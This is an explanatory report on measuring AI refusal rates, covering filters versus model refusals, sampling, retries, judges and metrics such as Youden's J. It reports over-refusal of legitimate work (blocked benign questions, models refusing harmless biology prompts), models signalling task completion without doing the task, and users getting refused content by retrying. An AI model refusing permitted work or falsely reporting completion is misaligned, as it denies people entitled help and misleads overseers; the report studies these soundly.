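# Measuring how often AI models refuse: the effects of random variation, accumulated context, reasoning effort and retries

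## What a refusal rate measures and what can change it

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines a request. It can be an apology, a task broken off halfway, or an empty reply with a code showing that a safety filter stopped the request. A refusal rate is the share of requests, attempts or tasks that end in a refusal. Developers, testing firms and customers usually quote one figure per model, but the same model can produce quite different figures depending on chance, what is already in the conversation, how much the model reasons before answering, and what the surrounding software does after a refusal.

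Refusal rates can be measured per request, per attempt or per task. A request is one call to a model, an attempt is one run of one prompt or task under fixed settings, and a task is a piece of work that may take several attempts. An agent is a model that works in many steps using tools such as a command line, so one attempt can contain dozens of requests. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of being refused, independently of the others, and any refusal ends the attempt. An attempt that needs 50 requests then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, chance of ending in a refusal. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark of biology tasks for agents, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to measure refusal over whole tasks, since one refusal at any step can make the rest of the task fail. A published rate is of little use without its unit, because 1% and 39.5% can both describe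 the same system.

### Why systems refuse, and who counts

AI companies train models to refuse because following some instructions does harm in itself. OpenAI (2025) gives self-harm instructions and help with a violent act as examples in its published specification of how its models should behave. Under that specification, models should follow users and the developers who build on the models by default, but for specific categories of request they should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe.

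Providers also run separate filters around the model. Anthropic said it used filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, because more capable models need stronger protection against misuse. So there are two kinds of refusal to count: model refusals, which the model writes in its answer or partway through a task, and provider blocks, which come from the filter.

Filters also block some harmless requests, and providers knowingly accept this. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is skilled at hacking, and that its filters will continue to block some benign uses. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist asked the earlier Fable 5 "What is protein?" a day after its announcement. The question triggered the filter, and the journalist was switched to a less capable model.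 Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

Some people count refusals to show that a system turns down harmful requests, while others want to show that it turns down legitimate ones, which is called over-refusal. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) analysed 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Outright refusals made up 12.2% of the interactions. The share was 43.8% for system hardening and zero for log analysis, so a different mix of defensive work would have changed the overall refusal rate.

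Either count misleads on its own. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index for people choosing between models, combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones of the same type. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests can rise together. In cybersecurity tests with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

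For people who measure capability, refusals are mostly a nuisance. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares methods of measuring how persuasive models are. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation between eight reliable methods from 0.252 to 0.342. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game in one of the tests, so that test gives no information about how persuasive the model is.

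### The path of one request

When an administrator asks a coding agent to check whether a server has a known vulnerability, the model receives much more than that one-sentence request. The request passes through a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and decides what happens after each reply. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model reads to produce its next reply, including standing instructions (the system prompt), tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the output of earlier commands. In a long session, it may also replace earlier parts of the context with a summary, a step known as compaction.

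Accumulated context can affect the refusal rate. At step 40, the context may include exploit code, scan results and an earlier refusal, none of which was there at step 1. The standing instructions in the system prompt also matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt than with no system prompt through the API, which other software uses to call the model.

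The assembled request goes to the provider, whose filter may stop it before the model produces anything. If it passes, the model starts to reason, and the provider's effort setting controls how much it reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning might help the model see that the server belongs to the administrator. It might also turn up a risk that the model would have missed in a quicker reply. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no clear pattern in refusals across reasoning modes, so evaluators need to measure the direction of the effect each time.

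Chance enters as the model writes. A language model computes a score *z* for every candidate token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A parameter called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

If a model had only two possible openings, one that begins an answer and one that begins a refusal, and the answer's logit were one point higher, the probability of a refusal would be about 27% at *T* = 1 and about 12% at *T* = 0.5. Actual refusals depend on more than a single token, but the same prompt can still get an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts from outside the harmful set that models had refused once and re-sent each one four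 times. For Opus 5, 30 of the 297 prompts with usable labels got both a refusal and an answer. Jordan treats such shares only as orders of magnitude because they change a lot depending on how disputed labels are handled.

A filter may also cut the reply off midway. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the caller receives a block as a successful response with the refusal marked in one field. A test script that looks only for errors would miss the refusal.

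The harness's retry policy determines whether, how often and with what changes a refused or failed request is sent again. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises programmers to read the field that gives the reason for stopping, and then to use the reply, continue, retry or fall back, meaning send the request to a different model. Retries affect the measurement, and the results they leave differ between harnesses. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, abort a run at the first refusal the harness detects. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a refused run remains a failure. On BOTS v1, a set of defensive investigations, a transcript that contains a refusal can still earn points if a later or retried attempt answers correctly.

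Human users also retry. In the conversations used in *RAW* (2026), a study of how people react to refusals, users retried or rephrased the request in 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal. In a spot check of conversations where the user replied to the refusal with an empty message, the model frequently produced the content it had refused.

In the last step, a judge (a rule, model or person) labels the response as a refusal or not. To label an agent's response, the judge needs the trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, because the final text may not be enough. The UK AISI case study gave agents a tool for signalling that a task was complete, and Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often called it without doing the task.

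### The rate as a function

A measured refusal rate *R* has at least seven inputs:

*R* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *P*, *C*, *E*, *K*, *J*)

Here *M* is the model with its sampling settings, *S* the safeguards around it, *P* the set of prompts, *C* the context the harness supplies, *E* the effort setting, *K* the retry policy and *J* the judge. *R* is the refusal rate the test would converge to if it were repeated endlessly. A real test makes a limited number of random draws, so it only estimates *R*.

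Now compare model A, tested under conditions *s*, with model B, tested under conditions *s′*, where each letter stands for everything except the model. The difference between the two published rates splits in two:

*R*(A, *s*) − *R*(B, *s′*) = [*R*(A, *s*) − *R*(B, *s*)] + [*R*(B, *s*) − *R*(B, *s′*)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models' refusal rates under the same conditions. The second is the effect of changing conditions on model B's refusal rate. Someone reading two reports sees only the sum of the brackets. To isolate the difference between the models, an evaluator must either test both under *s*, which makes the second bracket zero, or estimate that bracket by testing B under both sets of conditions. Even then, the first bracket applies only to *s*, and the gap might widen or reverse at another effort setting.

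In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, a model always refuses 10, refuses another 20 half the time and always answers the other 70. One attempt per prompt gives an expected refusal rate of 20%. If the harness re-sends each refused prompt once, and the report counts only prompts refused both times, the expected rate is (10 + 20 × ¼) / 100, or 15%. The five-point difference comes entirely from *K*, although it looks like a difference in willingness to help.

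Safeguards produce larger gaps. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look dangerous. Jordan found that the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of them for Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused 9.9%. It was blocked on only 146 of the 7,664 prompts in the whole pool, so its total on this set could be at most 21%. Counting filter blocks, Opus 5 therefore turned down more of these prompts than Sol, even though the model itself refused fewer.

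Published comparisons often mix these inputs. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models at their makers' own endpoints and open-weight models locally without safety filters. This fits its stated aim of simulating what a motivated actor could do with each model, but a gap between a proprietary and an open model in its results may come from *S*. Wintermute and colleagues found a range of 7% to 74% on legitimate biology tasks across 16 pairings of model and harness, so the range can't be attributed to the models alone.

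Results that share a benchmark name may not be comparable either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry for a widely used set of harmful requests, draws on a leaderboard that gives each request to the model directly and grades the responses with its own classifier. The original evaluation wrapped the requests in 16 attack methods and used a different judge. For XSTest, a test of over-refusal, Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the leaderboard ran the model without a system prompt and that the original labels came from two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge on a four-level scale. The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

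### Deciding what the number must support

The inputs to fix, and their values, depend on the claim that a refusal rate has to support, so evaluators need to settle the claim before choosing prompts or a harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers a workable scheme that distinguishes three kinds of claim and matches each with a harness.

| Claim | What the evaluator wants to know | Harness |
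|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the system do the task when the setup draws out its best credible performance? | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use |
| Safeguard performance | Do the safeguards hold against the relevant behaviour or attack? | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for the adversary in question |
| Controlled comparison | Does system A outperform system B under shared conditions? | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance |

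OpenAI's own models undergo the kind of evaluations its playbook covers, so the company has a stake in the advice. It suggests Codex CLI, its open-source coding agent, as a possible shared harness, and asks capability evaluators to use Codex as a minimum baseline for OpenAI models. A harness that a company builds around its own models may suit them better than it suits a rival's models, which is a good reason to run a comparison in a second harness too. The advice to test at full strength is less likely to be self-serving, since following it tends to make a developer's models look more dangerous.

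When an evaluator is measuring capability, a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. If a model would solve 60% of a set of tasks but refuses a fifth of them, and the refused tasks are as hard as the rest, it scores 48%. Evaluators may therefore retry refused tasks and use whichever effort setting gives the best results, as long as they report both. OpenAI asks evaluators to report whether refusals occurred and how many samples they compromised. Evaluators may also remove the filters, as the UK AI Security Institute did when, according to OpenAI, it switched off the cyber classifiers in one set of tests to measure underlying capability. A refusal rate from such a run does not describe the product customers use.

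A test that supports a claim about safeguards needs to run with the filters on, in the exact configuration the claim covers, and to treat retries as an attacker's repeated attempts. Suppose a system refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten and each attempt is an independent draw. Testing each prompt once gives a 90% refusal rate, but an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. The test should allow as many attempts as the assumed adversary could make and cover every reasoning effort setting open to that adversary, including the one at which the system refuses least. OpenAI cautions that too generous a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

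A controlled comparison gives both systems the same retry policy. Otherwise, a silent retry in one harness would lower that system's refusal rate but not the other's. The simplest policy is to allow no retries and count every repeat as a separate attempt. Reasoning effort has to follow a rule fixed beforehand, because an evaluator who picks each model's setting after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking.

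Over-refusal in everyday use fits none of the three very well. A hospital or security team that wants to know how often a product refuses its staff's requests is asking about ordinary behaviour, and OpenAI says that the playbook does not try to settle how to evaluate what it calls propensity-related claims. The natural setup is the product as it ships, with its own harness, filters on, default effort and any automatic retries. It makes sense to report the refusal rate both before and after those retries, since a request that succeeds on the third try still takes more of the user's time and money.

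## Deciding what counts as a refusal and who made it

After a test, the evaluator has to decide which logs contain refusals. Crashes, empty replies and filtered requests can look alike in a log, so the count can be wrong even before a judge reads the logs. Wintermute and colleagues sorted their biology runs in two steps that also work for other tests. A script with fixed rules first divided the runs into provider blocks, harness errors and genuine attempts. A judge model then read the full trajectory of each genuine attempt and marked the ones in which the tested model itself declined.

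### Errors, empty replies and provider blocks

The first step is to exclude harness errors, such as timeouts, rate limits and crashed containers. These don't show whether a model is willing to help, so the evaluator should rerun the attempt or report it as missing. Some providers return blocks as errors, though, so the script has to check each error for signs of a block before discarding it.

The Anthropic blocks described above arrive as successful responses with an empty content list, and only the `stop_reason` field shows the refusal. A simple script that looks for the first piece of text in the reply returns an empty string. The block then looks like an empty answer from the model, so a grader may mark it wrong, or a clean-up script may delete it as a failed run. Anthropic advises developers to track refusals as a separate signal.

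An empty reply wasn't necessarily blocked. According to Anthropic's guide to stop reasons, Claude sometimes ends its turn normally with two or three tokens and no content, typically after a tool result. One common cause is a harness that inserts text immediately after the result. Replies can also stop short because they reach the token limit or fill the context window. When a filter cuts a reply off midway, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. A judge could easily mistake that text for the start of a helpful answer.

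OpenAI's blocks can look like technical faults. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, suspicious requests to its cyber models can return an API error with the code `cyber_policy`, sometimes in the middle of a streamed reply. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a GPT-5 user posted a block that came back as an "invalid_request_error", as if the script had sent a malformed request. Such errors can distort a refusal count. If a provider blocks 20 of 100 prompts by returning errors, and the test harness drops errors, it records no refusals in 80 runs. If another provider blocks the same number by returning successful but empty responses, the harness records no refusals in 100 runs, 20 of which look like wrong answers.

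Tests with harmful prompts can also get an account restricted. According to OpenAI's *safety checks* documentation page, repeated flags can lead to errors or loss of access for one user or a whole organisation. After that, harmless prompts fail too. The error code `cyber_policy` can mean either that a filter stopped a single request or that OpenAI has suspended access because of earlier traffic. An evaluator can check which by sending a plainly harmless request after each such error. If that also fails, the runs since the restriction began need repeating.

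A script recognises a block by its signature, the code or phrase that comes with it. Wintermute and colleagues matched Anthropic's refusal code and one set phrase each for OpenAI and xAI. They say that Google filters requests too but list no signature for it, so blocks on Gemini may have been counted as model refusals or as runs with no output. Set phrases also go out of date. OpenAI's was "limited access to this content for safety reasons", but in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, another forum thread, a user reports a message since GPT-5.6 that begins "This content can't be shown." That message appears in ChatGPT and Codex, and the API may word it differently, but it's a good reason to recheck the list of signatures for every new model and product.

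The log should also keep any reason the provider gives. One of Anthropic's block categories, "reasoning_extraction", covers prompts that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. A harness that makes the model fill in a reasoning field before each answer can trigger this block on any task. The evaluator should fix the template and rerun those attempts, because the task didn't cause the blocks. If the harness uses a fallback model, the log may also contain a normal answer from that model, which needs its own label.

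### What the judge has to read

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges ten times each. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model, which the Institute calls B4, refused in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. The harness treated each apology as a wrong answer and let the run continue, so these transcripts reached about 800 messages. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Anyone who measured effort by transcript length or tool calls would have mistaken these refusals for sustained attempts to solve the challenges.

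Three other models started some tasks and later stopped engaging with them. They said the task was impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and made no more tool calls. The Institute calls these eventual soft refusals, but the label covers both models that refuse because the next step looks harmful and models that give up because, for example, they can't find a file. In one transcript, a model wrote a long farewell explaining that it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse, which is a failure of ability or of the setup. The judge therefore has to record why a model stopped as well as that it stopped, and check claims such as "I don't have access" against the tool results.

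The Institute first read a sample of failed runs by hand, then ran keyword searches and had a language model tag individual messages. The keyword results depended heavily on the phrase chosen. A standard apology appeared in 10% of the transcripts of a model called B5, while a usage-policy flag appeared in 31%, so a search for the apology alone would have missed most of the affected runs. The tagging model read one message at a time and didn't see the tool calls, so it would have had trouble telling a late refusal from a run that had got stuck.

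Partial help is harder to label. A model might complete three parts of a request and withhold the fourth, or answer a narrower question than the one the user asked. The evaluator needs a written rule for such cases before labelling starts, and the safest is to give them their own label.

| What the log shows | Label |
|---|---|
| Timeout, rate limit, server failure or crashed container, with no sign of a block | Harness error |
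| Normal stop with no content | Empty run |
| Reply cut off at the token or context limit | Truncated run |
| Provider's refusal code or block message, with or without partial text | Provider block |
| A block that also stops a plainly harmless request | Account restriction |
| Model declines, in its text or through a tool | Model refusal |
| Model starts work, then stops and gives a policy or safety reason | Late model refusal |
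| Model does part of the task and withholds or waters down the rest | Partial help |
| Model starts work, then stops because it can't continue | Abandoned attempt |

### Provider blocks against model refusals

BioSecBench-Refusal, from July 2026, shows how much information a single refusal rate can leave out. It has 61 "Routine" tasks, which Wintermute and colleagues adapted from published research, and 46 "Red-Team" tasks with a concealed hazard. In one Routine task, the model is asked for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. In a Red-Team task, it is asked how to produce the protein in an attached file, and only inspecting the sequence reveals that the protein is a toxin.

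The range of 7% to 74% mentioned earlier is for the Routine tasks, which the team ran three times on each of the 16 pairs of model and harness. The team ran the Red-Team tasks the same way, and refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62%. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both sets of tasks. Nearly every pair refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the dangerous Red-Team tasks.

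In most pairs, the filter was responsible for more refusals than the model. On Routine tasks, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts, and the model itself refused another 4%. Only 60% of the attempts reached the model, so it refused 6.7% of those (4 out of 60). It might well have refused many of the blocked tasks too, so with the filter off, its refusal rate on the whole set could be anywhere from 4% to 44%. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how cautious GPT-5.5 is, and a reader can't tell from the 44% total alone whether the model or the filter is the obstacle. A laboratory might deal with the filter by applying for vetted access, while a model refusal might call for a different prompt or model.

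Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task should be accepted, without doing it. In one harness, the provider's filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and GPT-5.5 itself refused another 20%, for a total refusal rate of 60%. The filter blocked as large a share as it had in the ordinary test, but the model refused a third of the tasks that reached it.

Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to surface wording. Routine tasks are full of terms such as "pathogen", while the Red-Team hazards are in attached data. They point out that refusal rates on the two sets have a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 pairs. That correlation would also appear if some providers were stricter about all biology. The higher refusal rate on legitimate tasks is better evidence for their explanation, since a filter that detected the hazards should refuse the Red-Team tasks more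 often.

### Runs that leave no verdict

The 107 tasks, 16 pairs and three repeats make 5,136 runs, of which 4,627 gave a verdict. The other 509 (9.9%) left no usable output. Wintermute and colleagues kept these runs in the denominator and counted them as not blocked, so their refusal rate is the lowest possible given the data.

Let *r* be the reported rate and *m* the share of runs that are missing. Dropping the missing runs gives *r*/(1 − *m*), and counting them all as refusals gives *r* + *m*. If every pair of model and harness lost the same 9.9% on both task sets, the figures for Routine tasks would move like this:

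| Reported refusal rate | Missing runs dropped | All missing runs counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (lowest pair) | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| 44% (GPT-5.5) | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| 74% (highest pair) | 82.1% | 83.9% |

The missing runs may not be spread evenly across pairs. Each pair had 321 runs, so the 509 missing runs could include all of one pair's runs and more than half of another's. A pair with half its runs missing and a reported refusal rate of 20% could have a true rate anywhere from 20% to 70%.

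Dropping the missing runs is reasonable if they failed at random, for instance because a server went down. It's less safe if a block can leave no output, as an unrecognised block on Gemini might. Evaluators should publish the number of missing runs for each model and set of tasks, along with the lowest and highest refusal rates possible if those runs were counted. If two models' refusal rates differ by five percentage points and each model is missing 10% of its runs, the missing runs could reverse their order.

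### One set of responses, several refusal rates

The choice of label can matter even more than the missing runs. In *RefusalBench* (unrelated to another benchmark of the same name), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 biology prompts to 19 models five times each. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and each set describes similar protein-design work on three targets: a benign one, such as a human protein; a borderline one, such as a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium; and a dual-use one, such as a toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents.

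Three judge models rated each response on a five-step scale. They found that 52.8% of responses complied fully and 15.8% complied partially, leaving out substantive parts and including explicit caveats. Indirect refusals, which deflect the request or answer a different one, made up 1.1%, and direct refusals made up 29.1%. The other 1.3% were non-responsive, meaning off-topic, cut short or empty for reasons unrelated to safety.

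Weidener and colleagues derive three refusal rates from these labels. The strict rate, 30.2%, counts direct and indirect refusals. The inclusive rate, 31.5%, adds non-responsive replies, and the lenient rate, 47.3%, also adds partial compliance.

They don't define their headline measure consistently. Their methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive replies, their results section counts direct and indirect refusals, and a supplement describes the main definition as all three together. Across the full set of responses, these versions differ by little more than a point. For some models on the dual-use prompts, they differ a great deal:

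| Responses counted as refusals | All models, all prompts | GPT-5.4 Mini, dual-use prompts | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, dual-use prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and non-responsive | 30.4% | 31.0% | 9.0% |
| Direct and indirect (strict) | 30.2% | 42.1% | 17.0% |
| Direct, indirect and non-responsive (inclusive) | 31.5% | 45.9% | 19.6% |
| Everything except full compliance (lenient) | 47.3% | 67.2% | 83.9% |

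Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's refusal rate could be 9% or 84%, depending on how refusal is defined, because it partially complied with 64.3% of these prompts. Weidener and colleagues found the same pattern of frequent partial help and few outright refusals in nine of the 18 models they class as frontier models. They also report that the strict and lenient rates rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The order is less stable on the dual-use prompts alone, where DeepSeek R1 has the lowest strict rate of all 19 models, at 0%, but rises to eleventh place under the lenient definition.

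Neither rate describes partial help well. The strict rate counts it as full cooperation, and the lenient rate counts it as refusal, even though the judges gave a safety-related reason for only 32.4% of these nine models' partial answers to dual-use prompts. Publishing the share of responses at every step of the scale avoids this problem by letting readers apply their own definition.

RefusalBench also merges provider blocks with model refusals. The scoring script records a filtered response as a direct refusal on grounds of safety policy without showing it to the judges. Weidener and colleagues interpret the safety-policy label on 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals as a sign of standard refusal templates, but to the extent that those refusals were filter blocks, the script produced the uniformity. They also conclude, more cautiously and with better support, that the benchmark measures what a user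 of each company's service encounters and can't show how much of it comes from the model.

### Whether the refusals fall on the right requests

A model that refuses few legitimate requests may be good at telling them from dangerous ones, or it may be unable to refuse anything. To distinguish these cases, Weidener and colleagues included a control set of 15 prompts that explicitly ask for help making something more harmful, request usable instructions and give no defensive or medical purpose. The researchers expected a well-behaved model to refuse these prompts at least 95% of the time.

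Eight of the 19 models met that standard, and three refused only one attempt in 75. Among models that seldom refuse ordinary research, the control set separates those that refuse selectively from those that rarely refuse anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 3.8% of benign prompts and 96% of the control set, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused no benign prompts and only 1.3% of the control set.

Youden's *J*, a measure from medical testing, combines both kinds of result in one number:

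*J* = (refusal rate on requests the model should refuse) − (refusal rate on requests it should answer)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses at random scores 0, however often it refuses, because it refuses dangerous and legitimate requests at the same rate. A negative score means the model refuses legitimate requests more often than dangerous ones.

Suppose models should refuse the dual-use prompts and answer the benign ones. A model's score is then its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on benign prompts. xAI's Grok 4.20 has the best score in the study, 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scores 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038, because it hardly distinguishes between a human protein and a controlled toxin. A ranking by refusal rate would make Kimi look like the safer model, since it refused 94.6% of all prompts and Grok refused 46.3%.

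An increase in a model's refusal rate can lower its *J*. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both refused every dual-use prompt. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% in version 4.6 to 90.9% in version 4.7, and all the extra refusals were of benign prompts. The refusal rate on those prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, which cut *J* from 0.667 to 0.234.

*J* depends on which requests the evaluator thinks a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so some biologists would call refusing them a mistake. When Weidener and colleagues replaced them with the 15 control prompts, *J* rose from 0.132 to 0.922 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and fell from 0.379 to 0.064 for GPT-5.4 Mini. A published *J* therefore means little without the two sets of prompts used to calculate it. *J* also weights both kinds of mistake equally, which may not suit a service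 where one dangerous answer matters more than many needless refusals.

On BioSecBench-Refusal, a pair that refused 62% of Red-Team tasks and 74% of Routine tasks would have a *J* of −0.12. Wintermute and colleagues say that their Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably set different thresholds for them. But a negative score is hard to defend at any threshold, because the pair lets through a larger share of the concealed hazards than of the published research.

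### Checking the judge

Simple agreement between a judge and a human reader can be misleading when refusals are rare. If 5% of responses are refusals, a judge that labels everything as an answer will agree with a careful reader 95% of the time and find nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that finds nothing, both are 0.95, so kappa is zero.

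Weidener and colleagues labelled their control set with a script that searches for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of a response. They tested the script against their three judges on 150 responses from the main benchmark. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of the responses (kappa 0.941), and in all four disagreements the script had missed a hedged refusal. This is good agreement for a binary label, but it doesn't show that either method would agree with a person.

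Weidener and colleagues measured agreement among the three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is usually calculated once for a whole data set, and zero means chance-level agreement. They calculated it separately for each response and report a mean of 0.887. On their scale, a response that gets three different labels still scores 0.333, so the mean looks better than it would on the usual scale.

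The three judges each chose a different label for 257 of 12,684 responses. Weidener and colleagues say that these splits were about the type of refusal and didn't affect whether a response counted as one, because 256 of the 257 final labels were direct, indirect or non-responsive. But the scale has only two other labels, full and partial compliance, so any three different labels must include at least one of those three, and the tie-break picks the most restrictive. The final label would therefore be one of those three even if two of the judges had chosen full and partial compliance. Only 2% of responses are affected, but the judges' separate votes would have been better evidence than the final labels.

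A single bad judge can distort results much more. In a follow-up test of different system prompts, Weidener and colleagues had to use a replacement panel, and one of its members, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of responses non-responsive, compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two judges. The researchers found that the affected responses were long technical answers. With the non-responsive labels included, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of prompts with no system prompt and only 77.2% when the system prompt told it to refuse if in doubt. Without them, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the bad labels had reversed the apparent effect of the instruction. The tie-break made this worse because it favored the most restrictive label, non-responsive, so the faulty judge's non-responsive label prevailed whenever the other two disagreed with each other.

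Comparing how often each judge uses each label would have exposed this problem early. Reading responses by hand catches errors that the judges share, but only if the sample includes responses on which they agreed. In RefusalBench's main test, an expert reviewed only disputed responses, about 26 of the 257, so the review could not catch a mistake that all three judges made. Evaluators should also read a random sample of the undisputed responses, including answers, refusals and empty runs from every model. If someone reads 100 random responses that the judge called answers and finds no refusals, the true share of refusals in that group is probably below about 3%. Outsiders can do some of this reading when trajectories are published. LatchBio, whose platform ran BioSecBench-Refusal, directs readers to a site with interactive trajectories in its summary, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

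Even a small error rate matters when refusals are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of refusals and wrongly labels 2% of answers as refusals. A true refusal rate of 10% would be measured as 10.8%, but a true rate of 1% as 2.9%. A judge may also label the same response differently on a second reading, which adds to the variation between repeated runs.

All models in a comparison need the same judge, with the same version, instructions and tie-break rule. RefusalBench falls short of this in two places. A different panel of two judges labelled the responses of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, because one of the original judges was also an NVIDIA model and the researchers didn't want a model to grade another from the same company. And the version of *J* that uses the control set subtracts a rate based on the three judges' labels from a rate produced by the phrase-matching script. If an evaluator has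 to replace a judge partway through, relabelling every model's stored responses with the new judge is the cleanest solution.

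## Measuring refusals that vary from run to run

If an evaluator sends the same prompts to the same model twice and labels the responses the same way, the two refusal rates will usually differ. The evaluator can account for this by giving each prompt *i* its own refusal probability, *pᵢ*, which is the share of attempts that would end in a refusal if the evaluator repeated the prompt endlessly under the same conditions. Many prompts have a probability at or near 0 or 1, and the others cause most of the variation.

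Suppose that, in a set of 100 prompts, a model always refuses 70, refuses each of another 20 half the time and never refuses the other 10. The expected refusal rate is (70 + 20 × ½) / 100, or 80%. But in one pass through the set, the model might refuse 7 or 13 of the 20 uncertain prompts, for a measured rate of 77% or 83%.

### Why the same prompt gets different responses

The most obvious cause is sampling, the random draw of each token. Temperature can change the refusal rate itself as well as how much it varies between runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that, in one set of repeated tests on fixed prompts, about 6.8% of responses failed its safety check at a temperature of 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

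Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against testing at temperature zero to avoid random variation, unless temperature zero is the setting of interest. At temperature zero, a model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the measured refusal rate can be repeatable but differ from the rate at the normal temperature. Suppose the outcome of each of the 20 uncertain prompts in the example depends on one token. If the refusal token has a probability of 51%, the model would refuse all 20 at temperature zero, and the measured rate would be 90%. If the probability is 49%, it would answer all 20, and the rate would be 70%. Users at the normal temperature would see a rate of about 80% in both cases.

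Responses vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a token's score shifts slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ.

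According to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They first diverged at around token 103. Many refusals are clear from the opening sentence, well before that point, so completions can differ and still get the same label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical effects hardly matter for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but are significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Prompts that a model is about equally likely to refuse or answer are therefore the most affected.

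*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 15 models at temperature zero and found that batching changed between 0% and 2.39% of labels, depending on the model. Some of these changes come from the scoring. In a smaller test of three models, a manual review of 63 apparent flips found that only 17 were real, which implies that about 0.16% of all labels had truly changed. Kadadekar then re-ran 55 cases whose labels had flipped. With standard kernels, 22 flipped again, but none did with kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. This is good evidence for the rounding explanation, although the models in that test had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

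Providers can also change a model or its filter without notice. Eight of the nine model names that Jordan tested didn't refer to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the test will measure whatever the provider is running that day. It can be hard to tell such a change from chance. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a prompt that asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement. At temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused it in 6 of 20 attempts (30%) through the API, and in 3 of 20 (15%) in a later round. Even if the model hadn't changed, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in nearly half of such comparisons.

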